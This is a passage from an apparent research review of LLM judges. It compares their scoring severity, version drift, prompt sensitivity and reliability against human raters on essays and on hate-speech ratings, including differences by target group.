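Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Sunkavalli's strictest judge scored 189 points below the human raters, or about one standard deviation of the human scores. Corsi and colleagues found average offsets of 0.8 to 4.2 marks out of 100, the largest of which was about half a standard deviation. Logits from different studies are even harder to compare because their units can also differ.

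The studies also gave the judges different amounts of help. Sunkavalli provided a rubric but no scored examples, while Jiao and colleagues supplied examples for every score level. Corsi and colleagues chose the prompt for each model by its accuracy on 153 assignments, and all three chosen prompts stated how often people had awarded each grade. Scored examples and grade frequencies both give a model information about the local standard, so they should reduce differences in severity.

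Some models, however, mark more leniently than people. In Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), the two versions of ChatGPT that marked the bioscience essays gave higher average marks than people in all but one case, and the largest average difference was 16.1 marks. Results on agreement also vary. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters.

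A judge's relative severity can change from one task to another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays but scored well below the trained raters on the English ones. The two sets of essays differed in language, students and human raters, so comparing them can't identify the cause. Sunkavalli isolated one possible cause by having eleven judges give a sample of the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. This changed severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. For several judges, the change was as large as the one between the Portuguese and English essays. A severity estimate from one rubric may therefore be wrong for another, even when the judge and the essays stay the same.

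## Repeated scoring: changes of model version, prompt and sample

The essay experiments measured each judge's severity under particular conditions, but anyone who keeps using a judge also needs its severity to stay constant. Human raters are prone to drift, which is hard to detect from ordinary marking. If a rater's average falls from 6.5 in May to 6.0 in June, the rater may have become harsher, or the June essays may be weaker.

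Testing programmes get around this by having raters score work whose quality can't have changed. Supervisors slip essays with agreed scores into a rater's pile, or ask raters to rescore essays without seeing the scores they first gave. To compare two years, they have this year's raters score a sample of last year's essays. With enough shared essays, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate each rater's severity separately for each period. Suppose a rater's severity is 0.2 logits in May and 0.7 in June, each with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.21, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

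An LLM judge doesn't tire, and if each essay is sent in a separate request, earlier essays can't influence its scores. Its standards change when someone changes the model, the prompt or the software that runs it. Human raters drift in different directions, so their drift partly cancels out across a panel, whereas a new model version affects every score at once.

### Five changes of version

Sunkavalli's essay experiment included five pairs of older and newer models, which scored the same 977 Portuguese essays.

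| Older and newer model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | 90% interval for the change in kappa | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 | .51 → .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 | .51 → .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 | .55 → .56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 | .47 → .50 |
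| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 | .50 → .53 |

The largest shift, 133 points, is about two thirds of a rubric step on each of the five criteria. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between grading two equally good classes, the second class would appear to be 0.74 standard deviations worse. The direction of the shift varied even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next.

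Sunkavalli used a sign-flip permutation test to check whether these shifts were due to chance. If two versions scored by the same standards, the difference between their scores for an essay would be as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose a newer judge scores four explanations 3, 2, 4 and 1 points lower than the older one, for an average difference of −2.5. There are 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to those four differences, and only two of them (all minus and all plus) give an average of that size. Chance alone would produce such an average 12.5 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the judges' standards differ.

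With 977 essays, there are too many combinations of signs to list, so the analyst flips the signs at random many times. Testing five pairs also gives five chances for a false alarm. Sunkavalli therefore recorded the largest shift among the five pairs in each round of flipping, and required an observed shift to exceed the level that only 1 percent of rounds reached. All five observed shifts exceeded that level. Even the 19-point shift was clear, because the differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points per essay, and their average over 977 essays therefore has a standard error of at most 3.3 points.

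Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity shifts while kappa stays within .02 of its old value. No pair met that condition, and in four of the five the interval for the change in kappa excluded zero. Much of this follows from kappa's sensitivity to the gap between the model's average score and the human average. Nova 2 Lite moved much closer to the human average and its kappa rose, while Sonnet 4.6 moved away and its kappa fell. The Llama pair was the exception, but the same explanation fits. The older model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the newer one 40 points below them, so the size of the gap hardly changed and neither did kappa. Someone monitoring only kappa could therefore have missed the Llama pair's 71-point shift, and someone monitoring only the correlation could have missed the shifts in all five pairs, since it never changed by more than about .03.

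Each of these comparisons is between two hosted services, which can differ in more than the models' weights, the numbers learned in training. The provider also chooses the software that runs the model, the numerical precision and how requests are grouped, any of which might affect scores. It can also change what an existing model name refers to. Sunkavalli had the judges score 12 fixed essays at several points during the study, which could reveal a change within a version but not how much of the difference between two versions came from the weights.

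### Versions with fixed weights

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, addressed this problem by using open-weight models, whose exact files they could fix in advance. Three pairs of older and newer models scored proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Each model scored the proposals twice, which shows how much scores change when the version stays the same.

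| Older and newer model | Shift in average score (standard deviations) | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Part of that change beyond same-version rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with a new version changed 59 percent of the top proposals. Rescoring with the same version changed about 45 percent, averaged over the two versions, so random variation could account for all but 14 percentage points of the turnover. For Gemma, nearly all the turnover came from the new version.

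An average shift also describes some of these changes badly. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific reasons for each one. When asked only to list defects, it still found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It had lost much of its ability to turn its assessment into a score, at least with this prompt and this kind of text. Its scores did not bunch together in this way on 48 code-review tasks.

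Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Regression to the mean probably didn't cause this, because the groups were based on the reviewers' scores, not either model's. Gemma 4 was also much better at separating proposals chosen as clearly sound from those chosen as clearly flawed. An update can therefore improve a judge and still make its new scores incomparable with its old ones.

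Such shifts may occur because a newer model knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same packet of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16, so missing facts of that kind explain little of the gap. A language model generated the packets, and expert-written ones might have had more effect.

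Commercial models gave mixed results too. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 selected proposals and by 0.73 on the larger set, while DeepSeek's Pro model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its Flash model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of chatbot answers and summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 for eight of the nine criteria and fell by 0.01 for the other. The DeepSeek and Gemini comparisons involve different product lines as well as different versions, so they are closer to changing judges than to updating one. These results do not support the idea that newer judges are generally stricter.

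### What repeated runs can and cannot improve

A judge can also give the same essay different scores even when its version hasn't changed. Generalisability theory, a branch of psychometrics, separates this random variation from other influences by splitting the variance of the scores by source. Sunkavalli could do this because all twelve judges scored every Portuguese essay three times.

| Source of variance in total scores | Share |
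|---|---|
| Essays on the same writing task | 56.7% |
| Writing tasks | 3.5% |
| Judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' severity on particular tasks | 1.0% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

The share for repeated runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points, so two runs on the same essay typically differ by about 61 points. Random variation alone may therefore explain a 60-point drop in one student's score after an update, but it can't explain a 60-point drop in the average over several hundred essays.

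Sunkavalli's dependability coefficient measures how consistently a judge scores the same essays across runs. The run-to-run variance is divided by the number of runs, and the coefficient is the variance between essays divided by the sum of that result and the variance between essays. With the panel's typical values, it is about .88 for one run and .96 for three. Nine of the judges reached .80 with one run and the other three needed two.

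This coefficient leaves out differences between judges. If the score should be the same whichever of the twelve judges gives it, the severity and disagreement terms also count as error, and the coefficient falls to about .60. Repeated runs of the chosen judge can raise it only to about .65, however many are made.

Much of the run-to-run variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 removed all of the variation for one judge and at least 38 percent for the others. But no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so strict judges remained about as strict.

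Averaging several runs has the same limitation. Sunkavalli predicted that the judges would be as accurate as a second trained rater, and tested this on the four sets of English essays. The test used root mean square error, which measures the typical gap between scores and gives large gaps extra weight.

| English task | Error of the best judge | Error between two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
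| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge beat the human benchmark only on set 8, the long narratives, where the two trained raters' rankings also agreed least. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the highest score among eleven judges on each set is likely to be partly due to luck.

More runs would not help much, as Sonnet 4.6's results on the Portuguese essays show. With three runs averaged, the model's error was 243 points, and its scores averaged 189 points below the human scores. That gap accounts for 60 percent of the squared error. Random variation between runs accounts for about 1 percent, assuming the model's variation was typical of the panel, so an unlimited number of runs would reduce the error only to about 242 points. The rest comes from consistent disagreement about particular essays and from errors in the human scores.

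Other kinds of rating show the same gap between a judge's agreement with itself and its agreement with other raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which tested judges of chatbot safety, five runs of the same judge agreed at .92 to .98, but four different judges agreed at .78. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a global health study, the average kappa was .90 between runs of the same model and .22 between models and people. Agreement among the people was also low, at .32.

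People can also be very consistent. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* compared repeated grades of medical exam answers. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its own earlier grades at .93 and GPT-5 at .85, while the self-agreement of three human graders ranged from .85 to .98. Claude Sonnet 4 also agreed with the majority of the human graders almost as well as the human graders agreed with each other, so a model can be highly consistent and also agree well with people.

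### Rewording the instructions

The prompt is part of the measuring instrument, and its wording can change even when the rubric's meaning does not. Sunkavalli had eleven judges score some of the essays again with a reworded rubric and compared the judges' order, from most lenient to strictest, under the two wordings. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of judges that kept their order minus the share that reversed, was .89 in Portuguese, where about 52 of the 55 pairs kept their order and 3 reversed. In English it was .56, with about 43 pairs keeping their order and 12 reversing, well below the criterion of .80 that Sunkavalli had set.

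Some of the English reversals may be less serious than they look. On the first English task, the original averages of eight of the eleven judges spanned only about 5 percent of the score range, so small changes could reorder them. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judges shrank from 33 to 26 percent of the range but remained large. A claim that one judge is stricter than another on an English task therefore needs checking with the wording in use, but the finding that judges differ greatly does not depend on one wording.

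Rewording a prompt can change the spread of scores as well as their severity. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt for Mistral Small 3.2, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, although it was still at least 42 percent below that of the older version. The same paraphrase had no effect on the older version, so a rewording that makes no difference with one version may change the scores of the next.

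Deliberately changing the scoring standard has a larger effect. Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, a larger change than replacing the model had caused in either direction. Scores for chatbot answers fell by 0.04 to 0.15, except for verbosity scores, which rose slightly.

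### Why one judge and one prompt are not enough

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu explains why an internal-consistency coefficient can't isolate the judge's reliability. Many users have only one judge, one prompt and one set of answers, and they may still want to report such a coefficient because it needs neither human scores nor repeated runs.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements, and knew which elements each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked every element as present or absent. The coefficient was KR-20, the form of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items:

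$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of elements, $p_i$ is the share of answers marked as containing element $i$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. On the 180 answers for which the judge gave usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would have had almost the same mediocre reliability, so the first figure alone is not evidence that the judge was at fault.

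KR-20 depends mainly on the answers. The correct totals had a variance of 4.67, and the variances of the ten elements added up to about 2.47, which gives a KR-20 of 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52. If every answer had an even chance of containing each element, independently of the others, the variance of the totals and the sum of the element variances would both be 2.5, and KR-20 would be 0 even with perfect marking. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that got 4.72 percent of verdicts wrong, as Haiku did, had a KR-20 between 0.01 and 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

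The judge's errors can raise or lower KR-20. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the totals vary more and raised the coefficient again. The near-perfect match is therefore partly a coincidence, and with only 13 questions in the analysis, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to +0.074. The main argument does not need an exact match, because the formula has no term for variation between scorers. With one judge and one prompt, there is no such variation to measure, so the analysis cannot separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers.

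Two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions had similar problems. With a pass mark of five elements, Haiku made the correct decision for 92.8 percent of the answers. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for Haiku and only 0.54 for error-free marking. The Livingston–Lewis method estimated decision accuracy at 81 percent for Haiku and 78 percent for error-free marking. This method treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set, so it counts variation due to the choice of elements as error.

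To isolate the judge's effect on scores, researchers need either correct answers to compare it with or variation in the scorer. In Zhu's study, the comparison with correct answers was much more informative. Haiku gave credit for 10.4 percent of the missing elements but rejected only 0.1 percent of those present, so it was clearly too lenient.

When no correct answers are available, Zhu proposes having the judge score every answer under several wordings of the same instruction. The analyst then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the answers, how much from the wording and how much is left over. This works even for a judge that always gives an answer the same score under a fixed prompt. In a simulation of such a judge, rerunning one prompt would have given a reliability of 1.00, while using three wordings gave .865 on average. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate,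 however, since 90 percent of the simulated studies gave reliabilities between .667 and .988.

Sunkavalli's experiment meets part of this requirement because it varied the judges and could estimate how much variance came from differences between them. But it estimated the variance components from a single prompt wording, so they don't show how much of each judge's severity comes from the model itself and how much from its response to that prompt.

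### Testing a judge on answers with known differences

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard set of tests called a judge datasheet. The judge compares two answers and may declare a tie. "Dark current" is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness, and here it means choosing a winner when both answers are blank or identical.

Another test uses pairs of answers that contain the same required elements but differ in wording. The judge compares each pair in both orders. If it chooses the same answer both times, it is responding to the wording, and if it chooses the same position both times, it is responding to the order. A further test varies the number of required elements in the answers, up to five, to find the smallest difference the judge detects reliably.

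| Model | Chose a winner between blank or identical answers | Chose a winner between equally good answers | Chose the same answer in both orders | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 99% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 26% | 0% | 8% |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model look almost equally bad at recognising ties, but for different reasons. Llama's choices nearly always followed the presentation order, so averaging over both orders would cancel most of its false preferences, but would leave nearly half of the smaller Qwen model's. The 67 percent for Llama is less informative than it seems, because the blank pairs repeated the same few prompts and so provided few independent trials.

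Usami and colleagues also told the larger Qwen model to declare a tie unless the answers differed in more than wording or style. Its false preferences disappeared, but the share of one-element differences it detected fell from 94 to 50 percent. In the additional cases it missed, it always declared a tie rather than choosing the wrong answer. Usami and colleagues first concluded that the prompt had changed the model's threshold for naming a winner but not its ability to tell answers apart, then withdrew that claim in an expanded revision.

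The revision also tested newer models and found that parts of the prompt other than the two answers can affect the results. Qwen 3.8 correctly declared a tie in every comparison of equivalent programs, but its rate fell to 86 percent when the prompt also showed a faulty third program that it was not allowed to choose. The third program did not affect the open-weight model gpt-oss. For Devstral Small 2, the wording of the instruction mainly affected whether its replies were usable. The scoring software rejected 188 of 306 replies under a neutral instruction and 23 of 306 under a strict one, in every case because the model had wrapped its verdict in extra formatting.

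## Placing models on a scale built from human ratings of hate speech

The essay studies had at most a few human scores for each essay, and sometimes no record of who gave them. Research on hate speech has a much stronger human reference. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe a corpus of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. They recruited 11,143 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to answer ten questions about the comments. The corpus was designed for Rasch analysis, so it includes estimates of how hateful each comment is, how difficult each question is and how severe each annotator is. Sachdeva and Boudol used it to place LLM judges on a scale built from human ratings.

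### How people built the scale

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, began with a theory of hate speech that has eight levels, from counterspeech and supportive comments through neutral ones to bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They then wrote questions that raters should find harder to endorse as the level rises. For example, a comment has to be far more hateful for people to say it calls for mass killing than for them to say it is disrespectful.

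Each annotator rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set chosen to illustrate the levels. The design gave ordinary comments four ratings each, while the reference comments received 500 to 1,200. These overlaps in who rated which comments connected all the annotators, as the Rasch model requires.

The difficulties below come from Kennedy and colleagues. Sachdeva and Boudol calculated the agreement figures on 70 reference comments. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, and kappa is quadratically weighted.

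| Question | Difficulty for people (logits) | Alpha among people | Alpha among nine models | Mean kappa, model with median human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | .779 | .860 | .896 |
| Respect | −2.26 | .810 | .874 | .920 |
| Attack or defend | −1.10 | .710 | .759 | .818 |
| Insult | −0.94 | .724 | .842 | .874 |
| Status (inferior or superior) | −0.51 | .542 | .734 | .815 |
| Dehumanise | 0.61 | .553 | .723 | .728 |
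| Humiliate | 0.63 | .635 | .820 | .764 |
| Hate speech (yes, no, unclear) | 0.86 | .662 | .861 | .700 |
| Violence | 2.22 | .697 | .758 | .872 |
| Genocide | 3.11 | .640 | .547 | .791 |

The order of difficulty matched the theory, and the infit and outfit of every question lay between 0.85 and 1.19. This makes the scale a demanding test for an LLM judge, which has to separate hateful comments from harmless ones. Its ratings should also put the ten questions in the same order of difficulty, with similar difficulty values.

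The scale is weakest at the hateful end. Kennedy and colleagues found little difference between the average scores of their reference comments for violence and genocide, or between those for hostility and dehumanisation. Annotators also had trouble using five answer categories consistently, so the researchers merged some categories. The Rasch model fits well partly because the researchers removed annotators whose answers fitted it badly, who rushed, or who missed obvious target groups. By the 2022 paper's count, 8,472 annotators remained, about three quarters of the original number.

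### A scale made from model ratings alone

Sachdeva and Boudol had their nine models rate 5,990 comments, each of which had at least four human annotators who mostly agreed on a single target group. They then fitted the Rasch model to the models' ratings alone. The resulting comment scores had a Spearman correlation of .916 with the scores based on human ratings.

That is close to the highest value one could expect. Kennedy and colleagues reported a reliability of .94 for the comment scores. If the models' scores were equally reliable, two measures of exactly the same construct would correlate at about .94. This ceiling is approximate because the reliability is for the whole corpus. The reliability is also probably inflated, because each annotator answered all ten questions about a comment together.

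The correlation is also higher because the comments cover a wide range. By design, the corpus oversamples supportive and extremely hateful comments, which are easy to put in order. In a sample with half the spread of human scores, the same degree of agreement would give a correlation of about .75. Anyone ranking borderline comments for moderation should expect a correlation closer to .75.

The questions changed position between the human and model scales more than the comments did. Respect, attack and insult were about as far apart on the models' scale as on the human one, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much more spread out. Dehumanisation moved up in the order of difficulty and the overall hate-speech question moved down, while the other questions stayed in the same order. A difference in units can't explain the wider spacing, because it would have stretched the whole scale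 rather than only the upper end.

### Why agreement did not reveal the disordered thresholds

For this comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol merged the answer categories in the way that worked best for human ratings. When they kept all the original categories, the models' thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status each had one step out of order. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no overall order.

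This can happen even when agreement is high. Suppose nine models answer "strongly agree" to the violence question for nearly every explicit threat and "strongly disagree" for nearly everything else. They will agree almost perfectly, but no level of hatefulness makes "disagree", "neither" or "agree" the most likely answer, so the five categories work like a yes-or-no question. Alpha compares different raters' answers to the same comment, whereas the thresholds depend on how the answers change as comments become more hateful.

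The models agreed with each other more than people did on nine of the ten questions. The exception was the genocide question, where the alpha of .547 was some warning of a problem. Alpha was calculated from the 70 reference comments, while the thresholds came from the larger set.

The disorder can't be blamed on the models alone, because the same three questions had also caused trouble with human raters, and the human scale reduces each of them to two categories. The answer options may be badly suited to questions like these, since it is hard to say what it means to agree only mildly that a comment calls for genocide.

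### Where the models fall on the human scale

With the comments and questions anchored at the values estimated from human ratings, all nine models were less severe than the median annotator, meaning they more readily described comments as hateful. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater of severity 0, GPT-5.4 had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, and Llama had about 3.6 times the odds.

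Half of all annotators fall below the median, so no single model is unusual for doing so. But nine independent raters would all fall on the same side of it by chance only about once in 250 times. Models that learned from similar text and safety training are hardly independent, so the result is better read as one shared tendency than as nine separate findings.

More capable models were closer to people. Across 33 models, severity correlated at .52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The analysis has 34 data points because the researchers accessed Kimi K2.5 through two services. The paper's text gives a p-value below .001 and its table of tests gives .0015, but chance is an unlikely explanation either way. The index accounts for about 27 percent of the variance in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods, more reasoning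 or better judgment of nuance could be responsible, but a correlation can't distinguish among these explanations. Many of the models also come from the same few companies, so they provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated models would.

A single severity estimate for each model leaves out large differences between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated an interaction for each of the 90 combinations of model and question and report 30 as significant. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the overall hate-speech question than their general severity would predict, and they were mostly stricter than predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The chart stars every result with a p-value below .1, and chance alone would produce about nine such results in 90 tests. A joint test of all 90 interactions gave a chi-square of 499.6 on 90 degrees of freedom, so the overall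 pattern is real, though some individual interactions may be due to chance.

These interactions are relative to each model's own severity, so a model can be stricter on violence than it is in general and still be more lenient than people. For example, with an interaction of +0.5 on the violence question, a model with a general severity of −0.18 would be stricter on that question than a rater of severity 0, but a model with a general severity of −1.27 would be more lenient than that rater.

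### A different construct or a more literal reading

Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that an instrument validated with people may not measure the same construct when models use it. Their most direct evidence comes from individual comments. One comment swore at an immigrant for not learning the language, and 65 percent of people called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of both people and models called it violent, but 75 percent of people and only one model said it also called for genocide.

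They think the models read the severe questions more literally than the human raters do. The genocide question is whether a comment calls for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a comment can be violently hostile without doing so. The models' answers may therefore follow the wording better than the human raters' answers do.

A halo effect could explain the human answers, since someone appalled by a comment may endorse every severe question about it. This would make the questions look closer in difficulty than their wording implies. In the human ratings, violence and genocide correlated at .93. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because violent comments often do support killing. But if part of it is a halo effect, the wider spacing on the models' scale shows that the models distinguished between the questions, which should not count against them.

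On the hate-speech question, the models seem to apply a broader definition than people do, and a literal reading does not explain the difference. Sachdeva and Boudol observed that models tend to answer yes whenever negative language appears near a mention of an identity group, and they suspect safety training is the cause. This question had the second-highest agreement among the models (.861) and the lowest agreement between models and people (.700).

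People and models also worked under different conditions. The annotation website underlined known slurs and added a note that they might be slurs, but the models' prompt had no such notes. Sachdeva and Boudol say they used the survey's wording verbatim, yet the hate-speech question in the 2020 paper is longer and includes an instruction that any use of a slur towards a person counts. Both differences should have made people readier to answer yes, so they can't explain why the models were readier than people. Annotators who saw no target group also skipped most of the questions, whereas the models had to answer all of them.

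The evidence suggests that people and models order comments in largely the same way but draw different boundaries for particular questions. Whether the underlying constructs are identical is still untested, but the two-source factor model described earlier could test this, because the data include ten answers from both people and models for every comment. Asking new annotators to read the severe questions strictly would also help. If their answers then matched the models', the difference would lie in how people read the questions rather than in what they think hate speech is.

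### Reversing the questions

Sachdeva and Boudol also had the models rate the reference comments with the questions in reverse order, starting with the one about genocide. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four with the lowest capability scores (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5).

Among these four, the odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighbouring answers rose by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS). Sachdeva and Boudol describe the larger effect as making GPT-OSS roughly half as likely to raise its rating, which is true of the odds but overstates the change in probability. If GPT-OSS had a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer in the original order, that chance would fall to 35%.

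The reversal covered only eight questions and left the attack and hate-speech questions at the end. The reversed prompt also dropped the example of comparing people to an animal from the dehumanisation question, so order may not explain all of the change in severity. There are no human ratings in the reversed order, so the experiment can't show that models are more sensitive to order than people are.

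Asking each question in a separate prompt mattered less for most models, changing their severity by less than 0.2 logits. The exception was MiniMax, whose severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, more than twice its change under the reversed order. That drop would be enough to move it from the third most severe of the nine models to near the bottom. Grok was no longer available for this test.

Sachdeva and Boudol took only one answer per comment from each model. They argue that repeated answers would not increase the standard errors much because they used so many comments. This is convincing for the analyses with 5,990 comments, but the severities, question interactions and order effects come from the 70 reference comments. Repeating the runs on those 70 would take little compute and would show how much a model's severity changes when everything else stays the same. They also acknowledge that other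 prompts could change the estimates and that the corpus is mostly in English.

### Severity towards comments about different groups

A judge can be lenient overall and still require more evidence when a comment attacks a particular group. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for this in the 5,990 comments by estimating an interaction between each of the nine models and each of the 14 target groups. Of the 126 interactions, 82 were significant, far more than the six to thirteen expected by chance at the usual significance levels.

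All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally called comments about gay people hateful less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally stricter than predicted and the less capable ones more lenient. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant interactions.

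These results show that models and people differ, but not which of them is biased. If annotators tended to underrate hatred of Muslims, the anchored scores for comments expressing it would be too low, and an unbiased model would look oversensitive. This is a real possibility. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano, 2022) showed that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with.

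The comments about each group also differ in more than whom they target. Hostility towards Muslims may use different words and arguments from hostility towards gay people, and a model may be responding to those differences.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) avoided the second problem by changing only the name of the group. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of test statements, and filled each with the names of seven groups in turn. Four models labelled the statements as hateful or not. For each group, they calculated how much more often a model was wrong about that group than about the other six on the same templates.

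All four models had a balanced accuracy of at least .95, which would pass most validation checks. But Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hateful statements about women clearly more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. Wang and Song then repeated the test with a prompt that included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

| Model and target group | Excess missed statements, original prompt (percentage points) | With the definition |
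|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview, women | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash, women | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, women | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 |

Wang and Song say that the definition left the gap for women intact. The first two reductions were not significant, but their intervals extend to about 4 points, so a substantial improvement is still possible. For immigrants, Hy4 got worse. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and the model's output cited this omission when it failed to flag statements it had previously flagged.

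The models' explanations suggest why they treated women differently. In Hy4's explanations, "I really can't stand women like you" was a personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people was hate speech. The researchers found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates they could compare. Wang and Song recognise that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the contrast is evidence about the criteria given in the explanations.

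Some of these readings are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so swapping the words can change the meaning. This difference can't explain every case, because Hy4 also missed statements about women in general. Human ratings of the same swapped sentences would show whether people make similar distinctions, but Wang and Song compared the models only with the benchmark's labels.

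In this test, the models did not clearly miss more statements about Muslims or gay people than about other groups. The test used different models, and its templates are so blunt that the models missed few statements, which left little to compare. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that some of the target-group effects in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus come from the wording of the comments or from the human scores.

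The two studies agree more closely on the breadth of the construct. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 statements, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such overlaps. In 24 of the 26, the models labeled abuse as hate speech although it targeted no protected group.

Controlling the wording also reduced apparent over-flagging. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people, but eight of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. On identical templates, its excess error rate was 3.6 points. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services often flag harmless text containing words such as "gay" but miss hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Because a system can wrongly flag harmless mentions of a group and also miss attacks on it,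 the two kinds of error should be reported separately for each group.

Other comparisons suggest that these effects depend heavily on the model. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in their thresholds for hate speech. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, gave models personas with particular social backgrounds. The models showed biases, but these differed significantly from those of human annotators, so a persona does not make a model a substitute for a person from that background.

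In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), OLMo 2 32B rated replies to hateful comments. Its agreement with human raters varied by target group but was not consistently better or worse for any group. For the coherence of replies, its rank correlation with human ratings ranged from .226 when the hate targeted immigrants to .491 when it targeted Black people. Agreement was low in general, which makes differences between groups hard to interpret.

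The writer's dialect can matter as well as the target. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) trained classifiers on labels from language models and found that those classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the African-American English tweets even more likely to receive a negative label.

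## Comparing scales fitted separately to human and model ratings

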